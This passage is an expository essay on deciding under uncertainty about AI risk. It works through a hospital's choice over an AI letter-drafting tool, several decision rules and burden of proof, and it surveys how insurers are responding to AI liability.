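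Bayesians are right that anyone who acts is in effect placing a bet. But a single probability doesn't show how much knowledge is behind it, which matters when deciding whether to look for more evidence. A Bayesian can record this by spreading belief over several possible error rates, as in the example of System B and its possible flaw. This works well if the assessor has some reason for the spread, but otherwise it only makes a guess look more precise.

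### Ranges, and the knowledge behind them

An assessor who doesn't trust a single figure can give a range. In an example from Wilson and colleagues, an evaluator says a model has a 25% to 50% chance of producing inaccurate information, rather than a 40% chance.

In 1991, the statistician Peter Walley explained such ranges in terms of betting. This evaluator would buy a ticket that pays $1 if the model is inaccurate for up to 25 cents, sell it for 50 cents or more, and refuse to trade at prices in between. An assessor can also work with a set of probabilities, which can include relationships between unknown quantities. For example, the hospital may not know either error rate but be sure that the rate for transplant patients is at least twice the rate for everyone else.

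An assessor who starts with a very wide range of probabilities may learn nothing from tests. If the initial chance that System B is flawed lies between 1% and 50%, 500 clean tests reduce it to between 0.007% and 0.65%. But if the assessor starts with every probability between 0% and 100%, the range after the tests is still almost 0% to almost 100%. Someone who was 99.9% sure of the flaw, for example, would still be 87% sure. For the tests to be useful, the assessor has to rule out some probabilities at the start.

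Risk researchers Roger Flage and Terje Aven proposed in 2009 that assessors rate the strength of the knowledge behind a probability separately from the probability itself. Knowledge is weak if the assumptions are strong simplifications, the data are missing or unreliable, experts disagree, or nobody understands the process well. The hospital could have strong knowledge of how often drafts omit a changed dose, since its doctors can check a thousand of them, but its knowledge of how often an uncorrected omission injures a patient is weak.

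Wilson and colleagues point out that the rating describes the available knowledge, not the quality of the assessor's work, so a careful study of scarce data still rates as weak. They also report some agreement among risk researchers that such a rating qualifies a probability better than other statements of uncertainty do. A manager can use the rating to see where more evidence would help most, but it offers no guidance on what to do when nobody can get that evidence in time. People who dislike an estimate may also be too quick to call the knowledge behind it weak.

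### The hospital's choice in figures

Suppose the hospital knows from years of audits that its doctors' own letters contain about eight harmful errors a year. Its best guess for the new version of the tool is six, with a range from 2.5 to 20. A manager who looks only at the best guess will adopt the tool, but one who considers the range may keep the doctors' letters to avoid the possibility of 20.

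To simplify, suppose the tool is either good, with 2.5 harmful errors a year, or bad, with 20. A best guess of six then means an 80% chance that it is good (0.8 × 2.5 + 0.2 × 20 = 6). The hospital could also run a trial, using the tool for half its letters for one year and then choosing. In those 10,000 drafts a bad tool would make about ten harmful errors and a good one about one, so the trial would almost always show which kind it is. These are the harmful errors to expect over five years, counting those in the trial as if nobody corrected them:

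| Choice | If the tool is good | If the tool is bad | Average at 80% good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors write every letter | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Tool drafts every letter | 12.5 | 100 | 30 |
| One-year trial, then choose | 15.25 | 46 | 21.4 |

If the hospital had to choose between the first two rows, the tool would have the lower average only if the chance that it is bad is below about 31%. A manager who can only put that chance at "10% to 50%" could not tell which to choose. If the trial is also available, the same manager can choose it, because it has the lowest average whenever the chance is between about 5% and 80%. It therefore helps to check whether any figure in the plausible range would change the decision before arguing about the probability.

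### Rules for choosing

When people can defend a probability, the usual advice is to choose the option with the best average result, or expected value. Someone who follows this rule over many independent decisions will tend to do better than with any other. The rule also counts the benefits of acting, such as the 5.5 harmful errors the hospital should expect a good tool to prevent each year. But the answer depends on a guessed probability, which often comes from someone who wants a particular answer. A vendor that persuaded the hospital to lower its estimate of the chance of a bad tool from 35% to 25% would win the sale without offering any new evidence. And if one mistake could be a catastrophe, there may be no later decisions to average it out.

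A worst-case rule needs no probabilities. It picks the option whose worst result is least bad, which in the table is keeping the doctors' letters. John Rawls thought this reasonable when probabilities are very unreliable, the cautious option is good enough and the others could have intolerable results. The hospital's case meets at most some of these conditions. The rule gives up an average reduction of almost 19 errors to avoid six extra errors in the bad case (46 instead of 40). John Harsanyi objected in 1975 that anyone who followed the rule in daily life would have to turn down a much better job in another city because the plane there might crash.

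Savage suggested a milder rule, which compares options by how much worse each could turn out than the best choice in hindsight. Keeping the doctors could lead to 27.5 extra errors, adopting the tool to 60, and running the trial to only six, so this rule favours the trial. Oddly, though, adding another option, even one that nobody would pick, can change which of the original options comes out best.

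The case for precaution is that proof of harm often arrives late. British factory inspectors warned about asbestos dust in 1898, but the country did not ban the last common kind until 1999. In the Rio Declaration of 1992, governments agreed that where there are threats of serious or irreversible damage, lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against environmental degradation. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects to stronger versions that forbid any action that might do serious harm. At the hospital, such a rule would forbid both the tool, because it might be bad, and the doctors' unaided letters, because they are known to contain errors. The Rio wording avoids this problem but leaves open how much to do.

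Engineers often add a safety margin, for example by building a bridge to carry several times its expected load. The margin protects against mistakes that nobody has identified, and the engineer doesn't need to know how likely each one is. The hospital could refuse the tool unless a test put the upper bound on its error rate at four harmful errors a year, half the doctors' rate. By the rule of three, that would take 15,000 drafts without a harmful error. Even a good tool would fail this test about 85% of the time, so the margin would usually deprive patients of its better letters. A margin also protects only against the kind of failure it was designed for. A bridge that can carry three times its load may still collapse in an earthquake, and a tool that omits little may still reveal one patient's records in another's letter.

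The last approach is to gather more information, as the hospital does with its trial. Developers do something similar with staged release, giving a model to a limited group of users first. Many have also made what Bengio and colleagues call if-then commitments. If tests show that a model could meaningfully help a novice make a biological weapon, for example, the developer must add stronger security and monitoring. This way, nobody has to settle in advance how dangerous future models will be, and developers have to take extra precautions only when there is a sign of danger.

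Staged release works best when early harm is small, visible and reversible. A developer that publishes a model's weights cannot recall them. A failure that occurs once in ten million uses will probably not appear in a trial of a hundred thousand uses. The patients in the hospital's trial would also bear some of the risk, because a bad tool would make about ten harmful errors in their letters, compared with four if the doctors had written them.

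A limited release may also keep information from the people who need it. *Restricted AI Models and Opaque Benchmarks Threaten the Emerging AI Insurance Market* (Risk & Insurance, 2026) reports a warning from the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re that Anthropic's restricted release of its Mythos model left insurers without independent scrutiny of one of the most advanced models. Outsiders learn from such a release only what the developer and its chosen partners tell them. This is a reason to include independent evaluators among the first users, and doing so need not make the release less cautious.

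### How much evidence is enough?

Each of these rules requires someone to judge which mistakes are worse. The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that scientists cannot avoid this judgment either. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist has to decide how much evidence is enough to accept one, and that depends on how bad a mistake would be. People would want far more evidence that a drug does not contain a lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles is free of defects. Philosophers call the risk of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis inductive risk.

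The hospital's figures show how this works. If the only choice is between the tool and the doctors, the managers should accept the claim that the tool is good when

chance that it is bad < B ÷ (B + L)

where B is what the hospital loses by rejecting a good tool and L is what it loses by accepting a bad one. Over five years, B is 27.5 errors and L is 60, which gives the 31% from before. The managers therefore need to be only 69% confident that the tool is good. If accepting a bad tool would cost 600 extra errors instead of 60, they would need to be about 96% confident. The customary standard of 95% is right only if wrongly accepting the tool is 19 times as bad as wrongly rejecting it.

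Richard Jeffrey replied to Rudner in 1956 that scientists don't need to accept or reject hypotheses. They can report how probable each one is and leave the decision to those who have to act on it. He pointed out that the same batch of polio vaccine might go to children or to animals, and that no single standard of proof would suit both uses.

Rudner had anticipated this reply. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability has to accept that the evidence supports that figure. In 2000 Heather Douglas added examples of value judgements that scientists make before they reach a probability. Pathologists who examined the same slides of rat livers from a study of dioxin, a toxic pollutant, disagreed about which showed cancer. Counting doubtful slides as cancer reduces the risk of missing a real hazard but makes false alarms more likely.

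The hospital's doctors have to make the same kind of judgement about a draft that gives the new dose of a blood thinner but doesn't mention that the dose has changed. If three of the 3,000 drafts were like this, the doctors could report either no harmful errors or three, and the upper bound on the error rate would be 0.1% or about 0.26%. Jeffrey's advice is still sensible for a vendor, because its customers have different patients and errors have different consequences for them. But the vendor should also publish the doubtful cases and say how it counted them, so that a hospital with frailer patients can count them differently.

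### Who should have to prove it?

The burden of proof determines what happens when evidence is missing. If the burden is on the vendor, a hospital leaves an AI tool switched off until the vendor shows that it is safe enough. If the burden is on critics, the tool stays on until somebody shows that it is harmful. American law puts the burden on drug companies, which since 1938 have had to show that a new drug is safe, and since 1962 that it also works.

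The case for treating AI developers similarly is that they have much of the evidence and decide how much of it to disclose. If critics have to prove harm, a developer can protect its sales by not testing, or by withholding the results. If buyers instead refuse products without evidence, developers lose sales by staying silent, and those with good results have a reason to publish them.

There are good objections to putting the whole burden of proof on the developer. Nobody can prove that a general-purpose model will never cause serious harm, so a strict enough standard would keep every such model off the market, including those that would save lives. Large companies can also handle the paperwork more easily than small ones. And the developer cannot show that the hospital's doctors read drafts carefully.

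It seems fairer to ask each party for the evidence it can most easily obtain. The model's developer would have to supply test results and notice of new versions, the vendor would add error reports from its other customers, and the hospital would measure how many errors its doctors miss. The formula can then be used to set the standard of evidence, which would be low for a tool that drafts letters and very high for a model that might help someone start an epidemic.

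### The evidence dilemma

Governments face the hospital's problem on a larger scale. In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio and colleagues call it the "evidence dilemma". AI systems change quickly, but evidence about their risks is slow to appear and hard to assess. If policymakers act early, they may entrench measures that don't work or even do harm, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed to those risks. The report makes no policy recommendations.

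In 2025, several developers released new models with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons, though nobody had shown that they would. The developers in effect took on the burden of proof, and accepted that the safeguards might sometimes get in the way of legitimate users. The formula supports their decision because the stakes are so unequal. If wrongly omitting a safeguard would do 1,000 times as much harm as adding an unnecessary one, the safeguard is worth adding when the chance that it is needed is above about 0.1%.

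Such commitments may not hold when caution becomes expensive. Twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, but Bengio and colleagues found that they typically lack the explicit numerical limits on risk used in aviation and nuclear power. Without such a limit, a company can decide how much risk to accept after seeing the test results. Competition makes this more tempting, since a company that delays a release for more testing may lose customers to one that doesn't.

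The dilemma is hardest when the only options are a permanent rule and no rule. Governments can also choose measures that produce evidence, such as incident reporting and access for outside evaluators, and put an expiry date on stricter ones. These are the policy equivalent of the hospital's trial, and they are worth having under a wide range of views about how dangerous AI is, but they may still be too slow. If it takes a year to collect good evidence about a model and developers replace their models every few months, the evidence will always be about a model that few people still use, and a government that waits for proof about the current one would never act.

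### What insurers do without a number

Insurers are a useful test case because they lose money when they misjudge a probability. Like Knight's champagne makers, they can turn a measurable risk into a regular cost. Many American insurers have decided they cannot yet do this for AI.

Since January 2026, insurers have been able to add a standard exclusion to general liability policies, which cover businesses against claims by other people. Its broadest version removes cover for bodily injury, property damage and advertising injury "arising out of" generative AI, according to *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026). By the end of July, insurers had filed such exclusions in 49 states and the District of Columbia. *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026) reports 4,078 filing records, of which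 2,369 were in force. This count, from a company that sells insurance, covers filings with state regulators and does not show how many customers have the exclusion in their policies. AIG, for example, obtained permission to use one but said it had no current plans to do so, according to *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (CSIS, 2026).

An insurer that excludes a risk from cover is applying a worst-case rule to its own finances. CSIS, a think tank in Washington, reports that an insurance industry body tested generative AI against nine standard criteria of insurability in 2025 and found that it failed three outright. CSIS considers the most basic problem to be that insurers cannot see which models a customer uses, what it uses them for, or whether its safeguards exist. The customers with the riskiest systems are then the most eager to buy cover,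 and insurers cannot tell them apart from the rest.

Past claims are little help in estimating the likelihood of harm because, as with the public incident databases, nobody can calculate a rate from the figures. Losses from false content produced with AI have ranged from 812 Canadian dollars, for a wrong answer by Air Canada's chatbot, to $25 million, which the engineering firm Arup lost to a deepfake of its executives. *Deepfakes and copyright suits are writing AI's first loss history* (Sellers, 2026) describes a study of 713 incidents and 249 lawsuits in which organisations that merely use AI barely appear. *AI losses are hiding inside existing policies, Allianz Commercial warns* (Rosanes, 2026) reports the insurer's warning that confirmed AI claims understate the true exposure because many losses fall under cyber and liability policies.

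Insurers also fear a single fault in a model that thousands of their customers use. Suppose 10,000 customers each have a 1% chance of a $1 million loss in a given year. If the losses are independent, the insurer can expect about 100 claims a year, usually within 20 of that, and can set aside $100 million plus a small margin. If one shared fault would cause all the losses together, the average annual loss is still $100 million, but in one year out of a hundred the insurer owes $10 billion, and premiums based on the average would not keep it solvent.

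A smaller group of insurers does cover AI. Munich Re has done so since 2018 and pays out if a model's accuracy falls below an agreed level. Its subsidiary HSB has introduced a general liability product for AI, according to Risk & Insurance's *AI Risk Is Here — and Insurers Are Learning to Write the Rules*. Another company, AIUC, puts a system through thousands of simulated attacks before insuring it. According to CSIS, such policies will pay at most $25 million to $50 million per customer. These policies show that AI is not inherently uninsurable. An insurer can limit its ignorance by covering one system for one purpose and testing it first, and can limit its losses by capping the payout. This approach combines paying for information with a safety margin.

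Insurers still have little evidence on which to base their prices. Joerg Proeve, an insurance consultant, writes in Insurance Thought Leadership's *Insurers Struggle to Price AI Liability Coverage* that he has seen no public demonstration of how to predict the frequency and cost of claims from a model's test scores. A hallucination rate changes with the test questions, the evaluator and the version of the model. He adds that an insurer's tests of a system it wants to insure are not independent. Gallagher Re argues that nobody can meaningfully price a model without independent evaluation, and insurers will otherwise charge extra for what they don't know (Insurance Business' *Insurers cannot price what they cannot evaluate, Gallagher Re warns*).

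Insurers' reluctance to cover AI risks is weak evidence that AI systems are dangerous, because an insurer needs very little doubt to refuse. If it declines a safe customer, it loses one premium, but if it accepts a bad risk, it may lose a thousand times as much. The same doubt can lead customers to seek cover. In a survey of 600 corporate insurance buyers that CSIS cites, more than 90% wanted cover for AI risks, and over two-thirds would pay at least 10% more for it.

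When insurers withdraw, someone else bears the risk. OpenAI's standard business terms limit its liability to what the customer paid in the previous twelve months, and CSIS reports that other model developers offer comparable terms, with exceptions mainly for copyright and similar claims. If the hospital's vendor had the same limit and charged $60,000 a year, it would owe at most $60,000 towards a $2 million claim. The hospital would have to pay the rest, unless its malpractice policy covers errors that began with an AI draft. The organisation with the least information about the model would then pay most of the cost of its failures, and the developer would have less reason to find and disclose them.

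*Why insurance companies should encourage solid AI risk management*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, proposes that insurers make full cover depend on good risk management instead of excluding AI. CSIS wants the American government to set up an incident database and license independent organisations to verify customers' safeguards. Verification matters because customers can easily promise safeguards they don't have. Proeve recalls that companies applying for cyber insurance used to say they required a second login step, but that about half the time they had not set it up properly. Insurers began to check only after a wave of ransomware attacks in 2020 and 2021. For the hospital's tool, a useful condition would be that the vendor report every change of model to the insurer as well as to the hospital.
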